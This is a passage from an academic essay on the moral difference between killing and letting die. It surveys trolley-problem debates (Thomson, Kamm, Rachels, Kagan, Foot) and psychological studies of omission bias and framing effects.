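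1. The bystander may not kill the workman when he could kill himself instead. Other things being equal, someone who wants to do a good deed, and can pay what it costs, may do it only if he pays the cost himself.
2. Morality does not require the bystander to kill himself. Dying for the five would be altruism beyond the call of duty, so if that is the only permissible way to save them, he may let them die.
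3. Now take the third track away. Most bystanders would not have chosen to die if they could. According to Thomson, such a bystander cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make someone else pay a price he would have refused to pay.
4. A few bystanders would have been willing to die. But the workman has no duty to be as altruistic as they are, and he has not consented.
5. So no bystander may turn the trolley onto the workman, whether or not he would have turned it onto himself.

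Thomson supports the opening premise with an analogy, quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012). Someone wants to send money to Oxfam and has enough of his own, but he doesn't feel like giving it, so he steals someone else's and sends that. Thomson thinks this is pretty bad, and that making someone else give up his life is markedly worse.

If the argument works, Foot's explanation no longer has a counterexample. The bystander may not kill one person to save five, and neither may the surgeon or the man on the footbridge. The driver is different because he will kill the five if he carries on. Thomson compares him to a motorist whose brakes fail and who can only go straight on into five people, steer into one person, or steer so that he kills only himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel, he can't plausibly say that he merely let the five die. Thomson holds that such a driver must kill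 one rather than five, and that he must kill only himself if he can.

Thomson's later view therefore strongly favours inaction for the bystander, who treats nobody unjustly by doing nothing, but not for the driver, who would unjustly kill five people by doing nothing.

Thomson had given the name "trolley problem" to two different questions. In 1976 she asked why the driver may turn the trolley when the surgeon may not operate, and in 1985 she asked the same about the bystander. She said in 2016 that she regretted having "muddied the water" in this way, though she thought it had done no real harm. By 2008 she took the problem to be why a bystander may turn the trolley but not push the man off the footbridge. She answered that he may do neither, which removes the problem.

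Thomson still had to explain why so many people, including her earlier self, had thought that the bystander may turn the trolley. She suggested that we notice an infringement of someone's rights more readily when the means are drastic. Pushing a man off a bridge is strikingly abhorrent, but throwing a switch is not, and we are too impressed by how easily it saves more people.

*Thomson's Turn, Dual Process Theories of Moral Judgment*, a paper on the manuscript of her article, tests this suggestion against two looped tracks that John Mikhail used in his studies. In both, someone throws a switch and kills a man on the loop. In one version, a heavy weight behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, while in the other his body stops it. The means are equally undramatic, but 62% of Mikhail's subjects approved of throwing the switch with the weight there and only 48% without it. So the drama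 of the means can't explain everything, but it may still explain a good deal, since the gap in approval between the ordinary switch and the footbridge is far larger.

### Who may make someone else pay

William FitzPatrick replied to Thomson in 2009. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubted that we can learn much about the bystander from the Oxfam thief. We already know that stealing is wrong outside exceptional circumstances, and a preference for keeping one's own money isn't one, though the presence of five people in the path of a trolley might be. The bystander can't be morally required to die for them, but the reasons to limit the number of deaths remain strong after he has declined to sacrifice himself.

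In *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), Robert Shaver objected to the step from what someone can decently feel entitled to do to what he may do. His counterexample is a person who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. Perhaps this person can't decently regard himself as entitled to blacken someone else's toenail, but if that is the only way to save the five, he is permitted and even required to do it. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft in his youth may be in no position to feel entitled to introduce one, but whether he may do so depends on the reasons for and against a draft. A bystander who kills the workman but would never have killed himself to save the five may have a poor character and still act rightly.

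Thomson could respond that everyone has a duty to accept a blackened toenail to save five lives, but nobody has a duty to die for them. Shaver considers a similar principle, that you may impose a harm on someone only if you would have been required to bear it yourself. This version of the argument is better because it no longer depends on what a particular bystander would have been willing to do. Shaver answers that we are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than that this principle is true.

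Kamm objects more strongly that the principle would also rule out ordinary rescues. Suppose you could save five people from drowning by giving them the life preserver that is keeping you afloat. You may refuse. Now suppose you have a spare one, which could save either the five or one other person. You may surely give it to the five, although the other person will then drown and you would not have given up your own life to save the five. Thomson could reply that you only let this person die, whereas the bystander kills the workman. But then her argument would rest on the difference between killing and letting die, and the point about who makes the sacrifice would add little.

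The part of the argument about willing bystanders faces a similar difficulty. As Shaver observes, everyone knew in 1985 that the workman had not consented, and most people still thought that five deaths were the more serious objection. If his lack of consent settled the matter, Thomson would not have needed the third track.

### Whether Foot's view is restored

Kamm argues that Foot's explanation gets some driver cases wrong, even if Thomson is right that the bystander must leave the switch alone. In her example, the driver can avoid the five only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge in front of the trolley. He will kill either five people or one, just as when he can turn onto a side track. If a driver must kill one rather than five, he must press the button. Most people would find this as wrong as it is for George to push. Limiting the principle to what the driver would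 be doing here and now doesn't help, because Kamm can stipulate that taking his hands off the controls would kill the five and keeping them on would press the button.

I think this is the most serious objection to Thomson's reversal because it doesn't depend on any verdict about bystanders. Even if bystanders must not intervene, the driver may kill one person instead of five in some ways but not in others, and the difference between killing and letting die can't explain why.

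Kamm nevertheless offers an argument for Thomson's conclusion that she considers better than Thomson's own. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the only path he could soon take to save five others. Kamm thinks he should turn it right. If he should let five die rather than kill one here, why may he kill one rather than let five die at the ordinary switch?

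Kamm's tentative answer comes from a variant in which turning right would cut off a life-support machine that belongs to the bystander and is keeping the five alive. The five have no claim to his continued support, so they would have no complaint about losing it. The five at the ordinary switch do have a complaint about being hit by a trolley, and Kamm suggests that this complaint is what can justify turning it towards somebody else. This fits the cases, but it means that letting five people die does not always have the same weight against a killing.

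Other philosophers have continued to defend the bystander. In *Thomson's Trolley Problem* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2017), Peter Graham agrees with Thomson's 1985 view that Foot's simple solution is inadequate, but finds Thomson's later view illuminating but mistaken. FitzPatrick has since tried to supply the justification that the distributive exemption lacked. According to Hallvard Lillehammer's introduction to *The Trolley Problem*, FitzPatrick bases the permission to turn the trolley on reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces.

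Helen Frowe goes further and argues that the bystander *must* turn the trolley, because people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or making an unreasonable sacrifice. Graham rejects that premise and holds that the bystander may either turn the trolley or leave the switch alone. If Frowe is right, a bystander who does nothing acts wrongly, even though she kills nobody.

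### Five people on each track

The permission to turn the trolley might seem to count against the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Derek Parfit argued in 2017 that such cases show that the fact that a threat is heading for one group and not another gives us no reason to leave it alone. Kamm's test with five people on each track is a reply to this, because turning the trolley there is clearly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kamm's conclusion that turning the trolley from five people to one, if it is permissible at all, is permissible *despite* the difference between killing and letting die.

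Kamm gives a smaller version in her lecture. A driver has stopped his trolley at a crossroads, where it will kill many people if it stays. He can send it left, killing Jim, or right, killing Joe. It seems he may toss a coin to decide. But a bystander who sees a trolley already heading for Joe should not toss a coin to decide whether to send it to Jim. The driver is choosing between two killings, while the bystander is choosing between killing Jim and letting Joe die.

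This is good evidence that the distinction still matters. But Kamm doubts that even a driver may toss a coin once his trolley is heading toward Joe, although he would kill someone either way. If she is right, part of the bystander's reason for not turning the trolley may be that it would move a danger from one person to another without any gain. That reason would apply to the driver too, so it can't come from the difference between killing and letting die.

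## Matched pairs of cases and what they can prove

Kamm's crossroads case relies on comparing choices that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die. Critics of the distinction use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. In the best-known example, from Rachels, Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies. One evening he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and enters the bathroom with the same plan. As he enters, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head under if he has to, but the boy drowns without his help.

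Rachels compares the method to a school experiment. To find out whether a candle needs air, a child puts one burning candle under a bell jar, leaves a similar one outside, and sees whether only the covered one goes out. The moral version varies only whether the man kills or lets die. Rachels calls this the Bare Difference Argument, and it runs as follows.

1. The two cases are exactly alike, except that Smith kills his cousin and Jones lets his cousin die.
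2. Smith's behaviour is no worse than Jones's.
3. If killing were in itself worse than letting die, Smith's behaviour would be worse than Jones's.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Rachels gives three reasons for thinking the men equally bad. They had the same motive and aim, so we would draw the same conclusions about their characters. The results were the same. And if Jones pleaded that he had only stood there and let the boy die, the plea would carry no moral weight.

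The failure of that plea also counts against the view that inaction needs no justification. Jones did nothing while the boy drowned, and he plainly needed a justification that he didn't have. Anyone who accepts this must reject that view, whatever they think of the comparison with Smith.

Rachels claims that the bare fact that one act is a killing and the other a letting die is never a good reason for judging the killing worse. He still accepts that some killings are much worse than some cases of letting die. Murdering a healthy person out of malice, for example, is much worse than letting an irreversibly comatose patient die. He suspects that people who find his claim incredible are comparing the murderers they read about in newspapers with humane doctors, whose motives and victims are quite different.

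### Tooley's symmetry principle

Michael Tooley proposed a general principle of this kind in 1972, and *Killing John to Save Mary* (Frowe 2007) quotes his later restatement. Suppose one action starts a process that normally leads to some outcome, and another action would stop the process before the outcome occurs. Suppose also that the outcome is the only thing about the process that matters morally, and that neither action has any other significant consequences. Then, if the motives are the same, starting the process is morally no different from deliberately not stopping it. Tooley calls this the moral symmetry principle.

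He illustrates it with two brothers who independently decide to kill their rich father. One poisons the father's whiskey. The other, who was about to do the same, sees him do it, but doesn't warn their father and withholds an antidote. The brothers seem equally bad.

In the usual objection to Tooley's principle, a captor will torture a child unless a captured spy gives up some information. The spy stays silent, which does not seem as bad as the torture. Tooley replied that his principle covers failing to interfere with a process, not failing to prevent another person from starting one. He added that stopping someone else requires interfering with what they are doing, which most people would think makes a moral difference.

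Frowe answers by supposing that the torture has already begun, and then tests the point about interference with a baby's pram. In one version, Anna pushes the pram and it rolls down a hill towards a lake. In the other, she pushes it across a flat park and into the lake. Betty watches each time and does nothing. Betty would have to interfere with what Anna is doing in the flat park but not on the hill, yet it is hard to believe that this makes her inaction in the park any better. Without his exception, Tooley would have to say that each of us has as strict a duty to prevent murders as not to commit them, which he did not want to say.

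Tooley could have answered more simply that giving up military secrets presumably has other significant consequences, so the spy's case falls outside the principle as he stated it. But this answer would also exclude most real rescues, because they too require some sacrifice or affect somebody else. Frowe makes a similar complaint about the 1972 version, which covered only interventions that take very little effort. The fewer cases the principle covers, the less we can learn from it about killing and letting die in general.

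Tooley also describes a case in which one person faces both options. John and Mary are trapped in separate chambers of a machine, and a canister is about to release lethal gas into Mary's. A passer-by can press a button that moves the canister to John's chamber. Tooley thinks it would be best to toss a coin, and that without a coin toss it makes no difference whether the passer-by presses the button. Frowe thinks the passer-by may not kill John to save Mary, which fits Kamm's view that a bystander should not toss a coin once the trolley is heading for Joe. The options are very closely matched, but the case will persuade only people who already share Tooley's verdict.

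### Whether the cases differ in only one way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Scott Hill found a second difference between Smith and Jones in 2018. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith could not have let his cousin die, because the boy was in no danger until Smith attacked him. Hill therefore adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and chooses to kill him rather than let him die. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

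Hill's original example included a slit throat, and his critic Kopeikin worried that the extra violence might mislead people. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill removes the violence. Jones is about to kill a boy with a gentle but deadly gas when he notices that a separate leak will kill the boy anyway. In one version he leaves the leak alone, and in the other he patches it and then releases his own gas. Hill finds killing the boy at least a bit worse than letting him die.

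Kopeikin's own cases make the difference between killing and letting die depend on the toss of a coin, and there the two seem equally bad. Hill shares this reaction but does not trust it. Suppose two drunk drivers mount the same kerb in the same way, and only one hits a family. That driver seems to have done something worse, until somebody points out that only luck separates him from the other. Hill argues that drawing attention to luck makes different acts look alike, so killing and letting die would seem equally bad in the coin cases even if killing were worse.

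That is a good reason to distrust the coins, but Hill's pair also has a weakness. A man who patches a leak so that he can do the killing himself wants more than the inheritance, and we may be reacting to that additional wish. Hill replies that preferring to kill would be worse than preferring to let die only if killing were itself worse than letting die. For example, if killing in a green T-shirt is no worse than killing in a red one, then preferring to wear green is not especially bad.

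The two versions also differ in a way this reply doesn't address. Once Jones has patched the leak, the boy is safe, and Jones has to decide again to end the boy's life. That could make his conduct seem worse even to someone who thinks killing and letting die are equivalent. And even if Hill is right, he has found only a small difference. The doctrine needs a larger one to explain why you may leave George in the fire but may not run him over to save two other people.

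Hill also uses a case from Graham Oddie, who thinks that killing and letting die are equivalent. A runaway trolley with one passenger is heading for a collision that will kill him. You can leave it alone or send it down another track into a brick wall, which will also kill him. The victim and the kind of death are the same, yet sending him into the wall seems worse. Oddie saw that this was awkward for his view and tried to explain the reaction away. Turning the trolley achieves nothing, so people may simply be objecting to interfering in someone's death for no reason.

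### Whether Smith and Jones are equally bad

Most people struggle to see any moral difference between the two men. Kamm proposes a test that might reveal one. Suppose we could bring the drowned boy back to life, but only by killing the man responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones.

Not everyone will agree with Kamm, since Jones came to kill the boy and was ready to do it. Even someone who does agree may think the men equally wicked. Smith took the boy's life, so there is a case for making him give it back at the cost of his own, whereas Jones took nothing he could return. The test would then show that the men owe their victims different things, not that one behaved worse. That would still be a moral difference between killing and letting die, in the pair Rachels designed to show that there isn't one.

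### From one pair to every pair

Even if Rachels is right about Smith and Jones, he has described only one killing and one letting die. In *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, Thomson uses a similar pair to question whether a general conclusion follows. Alfred wants his wife dead and puts cleaning fluid in her coffee. Bert also wants his wife dead. She puts cleaning fluid in her own coffee, mistaking it for cream, and Bert does not give her the antidote he happens to have. What Bert does is just as bad as what Alfred does, and so, the argument goes, killing isn't worse than letting die.

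Thomson replies with a parody. Alfrieda wants a man dead and cuts off his head. Bertha also wants a man dead and punches him on the nose, knowing that he has a peculiar condition that will make the punch fatal. Bertha's conduct is just as bad as Alfrieda's. By the same reasoning, cutting off a man's head would be no worse than punching him on the nose. The course handout *Thomson, Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* gives her diagnosis that, whatever people mean when they say killing is worse, they can't mean that it is worse in every pair of acts that are otherwise as similar as possible.

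The parody works against anyone who concludes simply that killing isn't worse than letting die. It is less effective against Rachels, who could accept its conclusion in one sense. Beheading is worse than punching because it normally kills and punching normally doesn't, but that reason disappears when both kill. Rachels similarly thinks that killing is usually worse than letting die because the motives and circumstances are usually worse. A defender of the doctrine wants to say that motives and circumstances don't fully explain the difference.

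In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects more generally to what he calls contrast arguments, such as Rachels's. These arguments depend on the assumption that if a factor matters morally at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. Kagan traces this to a further assumption, that the moral status of an act is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If doing harm always adds the same amount to the case against an act, one pair of cases is enough to show how much it adds.

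One of his reasons for doubt is that some well-matched pairs seem to show that killing is no worse than letting die, while others seem to show that it is worse. Both conclusions can't be true, so something must be wrong with inferring either one from a single pair.

Richard Trammell supplied a pair of the opposite kind. In one case, someone threatens to steal $1,000 from you unless you shoot a stranger. In the other, you can save a stranger's life by paying $1,000. Shooting seems much worse than refusing to pay, although either way you keep $1,000 and a stranger dies.

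Rachels admits that he shares this reaction at first, but he comes to distrust it. He argues that you keep the money and the stranger dies whether you shoot or refuse to pay, and asks why there should then be a big moral difference. This does little to answer his opponents, because they deny that only the final combination of lives and money matters.

He also suggests that belief in the distinction is self-serving. People in rich countries gain a lot from a strict ban on killing and would lose a lot if they had to take seriously a duty to save the starving. That may explain why the belief is popular, but a convenient belief can still be true. Hill similarly objects to the idea that news reports have taught people to think killing is worse, since the media may report so many killings because people already think so.

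Rachels responds differently to another opposing pair, from Daniel Dinello. One patient will die within two hours without a new heart, and another will die within about four without a new kidney. A doctor can wait for the heart patient to die and use his kidney, or kill the kidney patient and use his heart. Killing seems clearly wrong. Rachels answers that waiting isn't letting the heart patient die, because the doctor has no heart to give him. But the doctor could take the kidney patient's heart. If that heart counts as unavailable because the kidney patient is still using it, Rachels needs to explain why that matters so much when both patients need it to live.

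### When a factor multiplies

Kagan also asks why moral factors should combine by addition and not, say, by multiplication. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a death counts 100 against any conduct that leads to it, saving five people counts 500 in favour, and conduct is permissible if the net total against it is zero or less. Suppose also that doing harm adds nothing to the case against an act, but multiplies whatever counts in its favour by a tenth. Smith's and Jones's wish for an inheritance counts for nothing. In Foot's two rescue stories, the agents leave one man to die, or drive over him, to save five.

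| Case | Against | In favour | Total against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones lets his cousin drown | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Smith drowns his cousin | 100 | 0 × 0.1 = 0 | 100 |
| Rescue I: leaving one man to die | 100 | 500 | −400 |
| Rescue II: driving over one man | 100 | 500 × 0.1 = 50 | 50 |

The difference between doing and allowing harm changes nothing in the bathroom case, where there is nothing to multiply, but it separates a permissible act from an impermissible one in the road case. No fixed addition could produce both results. To make Rescue II impermissible, doing harm would have to add more than 400 to the total, which would make Smith's total more than five times Jones's.

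A factor can even have opposite effects in different cases. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy and for a vicious person to be unhappy. This view would be impossible if the value of two facts together were always the sum of their separate values, but Brown points out that this simple rule is absurd. "It is raining and it is raining" states the same fact as "it is raining", so the value of that fact would have to be twice itself, which is possible only if it is zero. By the same reasoning, every fact would have zero value. A more careful rule, which avoids counting any part twice, is compatible with the Kantian view. So the contrast argument can't be defended just by insisting that values must add up in some way.

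Kagan rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but his argument here prevents its critics from using a single matched pair to prove that it never matters. His own case against constraints therefore has to rest on something else. Defenders of the distinction face the same limit, since one pair like Trammell's can't prove that doing harm is harder to justify in every case. But if Trammell's pair is properly matched and our verdict on it is right, the distinction matters at least sometimes, which contradicts Rachels's claim that it never does.

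### Why the difference might come and go

Kamm agrees with Kagan that a factor can behave differently in different contexts. In *Off Her Trolley?* (2008), Norcross replies that this is too easy to say. Rachels's Smith and Jones are both in bathrooms, but it would be ridiculous to suggest that his result holds only there. Someone who thinks it holds only for people with evil motives has to explain why motives should affect whether the distinction matters. Norcross concludes that Rachels has at least put the burden of proof on his opponents.

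Kamm offers an explanation based on features that letting die always has and killing only sometimes has. For instance, someone we let die loses only a life that he would have had with our help. Unplugging Thomson's violinist has this feature too, even if it is a killing. Kamm argues that if this feature makes such killings less bad, that is evidence that letting die is better in itself. Norcross objects that the moral difference would then lie in the feature. He compares Kamm's argument to his grandfather's belief that a pint of Guinness a day was better for you than any other amount. Even if that is true, it would be silly to say that a pint is better than a glass, because a glass may hold a pint.

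Foot's answer to Rachels meets Norcross's demand more directly. Foot says that Jones breaks a positive duty, which comes from both charity and the special care we owe to children, while Smith breaks a negative one. She sees no particular reason to call Jones's failure less bad. But the men do wrong in different ways, so we have no reason to expect the two kinds of wrong to be equally bad in every case. In her rescue stories, saving five people overrides the positive duty but not the negative one, whereas nothing overrides either duty in the bathroom case.

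Rachels thinks that an appeal to different duties fails in the medical cases that concern him most, because the patient is close at hand and helping him is the doctor's job, so the duty to help is as strict as the duty not to harm. Foot could agree that the doctor's duty to help is strict and still hold that some considerations override it without making killing permissible. For example, she thinks it arguable that non-voluntary passive euthanasia, in which doctors let a patient die without his request, is sometimes justifiable when killing him would not be.

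Quinn replies that Rachels has tested the wrong claim, because the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify harm. He compares police and private break-ins to show that a right can be easier to override without its violation being any less bad. Blame, he writes, depends "very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how easily a right can be overridden (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Smith and Jones are alike in motive and expected harm, so Quinn would expect them to be equally bad.

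To test Quinn's claim, a pair has to give both agents a reason that carries some weight. Trammell's pair does this, because $1,000 is a real loss. So does Woollard's pair about Bob and his snakebite, where driving past Victor seems justified but pushing the boulder onto him does not. Rachels could still say that these reactions are mistaken, but he can't show this by pointing to Smith and Jones, because they have no good reason for what they do.

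## How people judge harmful acts and omissions in experiments

Rachels and his opponents mostly test the distinction against their own reactions and those they expect from readers. Since about 1990, psychologists have put similar cases to larger groups. Most of their experiments compare harmful actions with harmful inactions, which they call commissions and omissions. They call the tendency to judge the omission less harshly, or to prefer it when choosing, "omission bias".

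### The early studies

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that would prevent it but might have fatal side effects. Subjects gave the highest number of deaths per 10,000 vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's chance of surviving would accept any number below 10. The average limit among 20 subjects was about 5.5, and it was about the same when the question was whether to support a law requiring vaccination.

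In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so a vaccinated child might still die of flu. The average limit rose to about 7, although the parent's action was the same in both versions. This suggests that people object to doing harm and not just to acting. But 7 is still well below 10, so at least half of the original reluctance must come from something other than an objection to doing harm.

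Ritov and Baron think the reluctance is a mistake. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and the victims are random members of the same population either way. Everyone is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. This is a good argument about vaccines, because nobody knows which children the side effects will kill and vaccination lowers every child's risk. It doesn't apply to the man on the road in Foot's Rescue II, who knows the rescuers would run him over.

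Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to rate people who meant to cause harm. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to play Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to the cayenne pepper in the house salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in others Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Thirty-seven students (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing, hoping to protect the guilty driver. Thirty-nine students (68%) rated the silence as less immoral than the lie, and none rated it as more immoral.

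One student said that "choosing to do nothing isn't really immoral", which is close to exempting inaction. Others said that John had no responsibility to warn Lendl, or that the witness had a right to mind her own business. The most common theme was causation. Of the 41 students who answered clearly, 31 said that how far they thought John had caused the outcome affected their moral judgement.

These results go beyond the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which concerns what it takes to justify harm. John has no justification for either speaking or staying silent, so Quinn would not expect his silence to be less bad than speaking.

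A follow-up with 36 subjects came closer to Rachels's story of the two cousins. In the ending where John stays silent, he is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it himself. Nearly everyone (33 people) said that John's intention was the same in both endings. Most of them agreed with Rachels that there was no moral difference, but ten thought it was worse to recommend the dressing, and none thought it was worse to stay silent.

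The same subjects ranked four endings to a story about a runaway train, which would endanger three men on one track or two on the other. Of the 32 who gave usable answers, 21 thought it was worse to switch the train towards the three men than to leave it heading for them. For the two men, ten thought switching the train towards them was better than leaving it heading for them, and nine thought it was worse. Spranca and colleagues argue that this pattern can't be due only to people seeing actions as more deliberate than omissions, because that should make them praise good actions as much as it makes them condemn bad ones.

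In the last medical example, an infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and the treatment removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Subjects preferred to do nothing in 13% of their comparisons. When the infection carried the 15% risk and the treatment the 20% risk, they preferred treatment in only 2%. Overall, they rated inaction more favourably even when they imagined being the patient. A right against interference can't explain that, since patients who accept a treatment don't violate their own rights.

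Spranca and colleagues call all this a bias, meaning a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals. That fairly describes a patient who wants to avoid brain damage but chooses the larger risk of it. But a person may also have the goal of not killing anyone, and refusing to run a man over is consistent with that goal. Anyone who calls the refusal a bias is already assuming that only outcomes matter.

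### Replications

Connolly and Reb's *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* is subtitled "Where's the 'omission'? Where's the 'bias'?" Critics of the vaccine studies argued that asking people whether they would vaccinate is simpler and more accurate than asking for the highest death rate they would accept. They also doubted that the effect would persist if each person saw only one version of a story.

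Some evidence concerns real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. But readers of such a magazine may not be typical parents, and the correlation doesn't establish whether the mothers' view of omissions led them to resist the vaccine.

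In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested the tennis and witness stories again with 313 Americans recruited online. They registered their plan in advance and showed each person only one ending of each story. People still rated the harmful action as more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. These differences are moderate, and the ratings of actions and omissions overlapped a lot.

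The new design answers one criticism but creates another problem, because people who saw only the omission thought the harm was less intentional, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in the witness story. Part of the difference in moral judgments may therefore reflect beliefs about intention. Showing people both endings, as Spranca and colleagues did, makes it easier for them to see that the intention is the same.

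*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 13 articles, found a similar average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests suggested that journals had published too many positive results, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

Side-by-side comparison can also remove the effect. In two experiments in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, people rated policies that would either damage a resource to prevent greater damage to it or let the greater damage happen. When they saw both options together, their approval depended on the total damage but not on whether the policy caused or allowed it. These findings may not apply to killing, since a resource has no rights against interference.

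### Different rules or different causes

Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge omissions more leniently than acts mainly because they are less likely to regard an omission as the cause of the harm. People draw the same causal contrast when nothing moral is at stake, so disapproval can't be its only source. This finding fits the students' explanations for their ratings of John. It doesn't settle whether the students were right, because philosophers disagree about whether failing to prevent something can cause it.

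In *Is there really an omission effect?*, Willemsen and Reuter (2016) argue instead that earlier studies compared actions and omissions that broke different rules. In John's case, for example, many people accept a rule against tricking an opponent into eating something harmful, but not a rule that one must warn him about it. When Willemsen and Reuter made the rules equivalent, the effect disappeared, even though the agent foresaw and intended the harm.

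This finding counts against the view that people simply dislike harmful actions more than harmful omissions. It is less damaging to Foot, because her explanation depends on negative duties being stricter than positive ones, and the experiment makes them equally strict. In her answer to Rachels, she also allows that breaking a positive duty without an excuse can be as bad as breaking a negative one without an excuse. To test her view, an experiment would have to keep the duties strict and give the agent a good reason for breaking them, such as saving five other people.

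### When moral judgement comes first

The experiments so far rest on the assumption that people first decide whether someone did or allowed harm, and then judge the conduct. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, report the reverse influence in two experiments, in which people were more likely to describe behaviour as "doing" when they thought it was morally bad.

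The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports work by Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) on the end of life. When a patient wanted to die, people tended to treat the illness as the cause of death and to say that the doctor had allowed the patient's life to end. When the patient did not want to die, they treated the doctor's behaviour as the cause and said that the doctor had ended the patient's life. This was true whether the doctor withheld treatment or gave a lethal injection.

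This is a problem for arguments that rely on ordinary labels. If people call an injection "allowing" because they approve of it, their belief that allowing is better than doing is partly circular. Someone who opposes active euthanasia, for example, can't defend that position just by noting that people feel differently about "killing" and "letting die".

But people don't always base their moral judgements on these labels. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions influenced whether people thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects influenced whether they called it a killing. They concluded that people did not base the moral judgements on the classification. So people who object to driving over the man in Rescue II may be responding to the case itself rather than to the word "killing".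 Foot avoided the problem by dropping the ordinary words and asking who had started the fatal sequence.

Other experiments suggest that people use more than two categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014) argue that people treat removing a barrier to harm, such as a safety net, as conceptually and morally different from both doing and allowing harm. If so, an experiment that offers only those two options may hide how people think about these cases. This would not settle whether philosophers should also adopt a third category, since common opinion about a particular case can be wrong.

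### The disease problem

Research on how wording affects choice poses a different challenge. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths instead of the number of lives saved. Only 22% chose the first programme when told that 400 people would die for certain under it.

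Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people mind a loss more than they mind missing a gain of the same size. When the options are described as lives saved, people tend to start from 600 deaths and see each survivor as a gain, but when they are described as deaths, people tend to start from 600 living people and see each death as a loss. Critics such as Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong use this explanation to question the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Killing a person looks like imposing a loss, and failing to save him looks like withholding a gain, so our different reactions may come from a general aversion to losses. If wording can change whether the same outcome seems like a loss or a missed gain, those reactions seem unreliable.

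Framing does affect moral judgement more widely. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, puts the average effect at 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. But in *Protected Values*, an experiment on environmental choices, the wording affected only participants with few protected values (values they refuse to trade off against others), not those with strong ones.

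The disease problem doesn't involve a choice between killing and letting die, because all the options are ways of fighting the disease. Kamm offers a case that separates the two contrasts. A plague of poisonous snakes will soon reach a town and kill everyone unprotected, so you are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom. Another healthy person is blocking the road, and you will arrive too late unless you drive over him. All six people are healthy now, so each stands to lose a life, but it still seems wrong to kill the one to save the five.

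Baron and Ritov provide some experimental support for Kamm's view that the two contrasts differ. They asked 62 students to compare two investors who had ended up with the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. Each would have done better by making the opposite choice. When both investors had made a profit, 42 students thought the one who had kept the shares would feel better, and the same number thought so when both had made a loss. This experiment concerned regret rather than morality, but Baron and Ritov also found little evidence in their other experiments that omission bias was greater for losses than for gains.

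A critic can still reply that people measure losses against what will happen if the agent does nothing, not against how things are now. The five passengers will die if the agent does nothing, so saving them counts as a gain, while killing the man on the road counts as a loss. Aversion to losses would then explain the verdict. Kamm, however, thinks this is the correct baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing, except where more than one cause would be enough to produce the harm. She and the critic can therefore agree about how people reach their verdict and still disagree about whether the baseline matters morally, which more data of this kind would not settle.

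Kamm also infers that framing can't affect the *correct* use of the distinction, since wording doesn't change what would happen without the agent. Colombo objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that this assumes a particular account of doing and allowing. Colombo still thinks our intuitions may be generally trustworthy, even if wording affects borderline cases. On this view, the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying people who are especially responsible for a harm. It is reliable in standard cases but less so in cases that are unusual or leave out important details.

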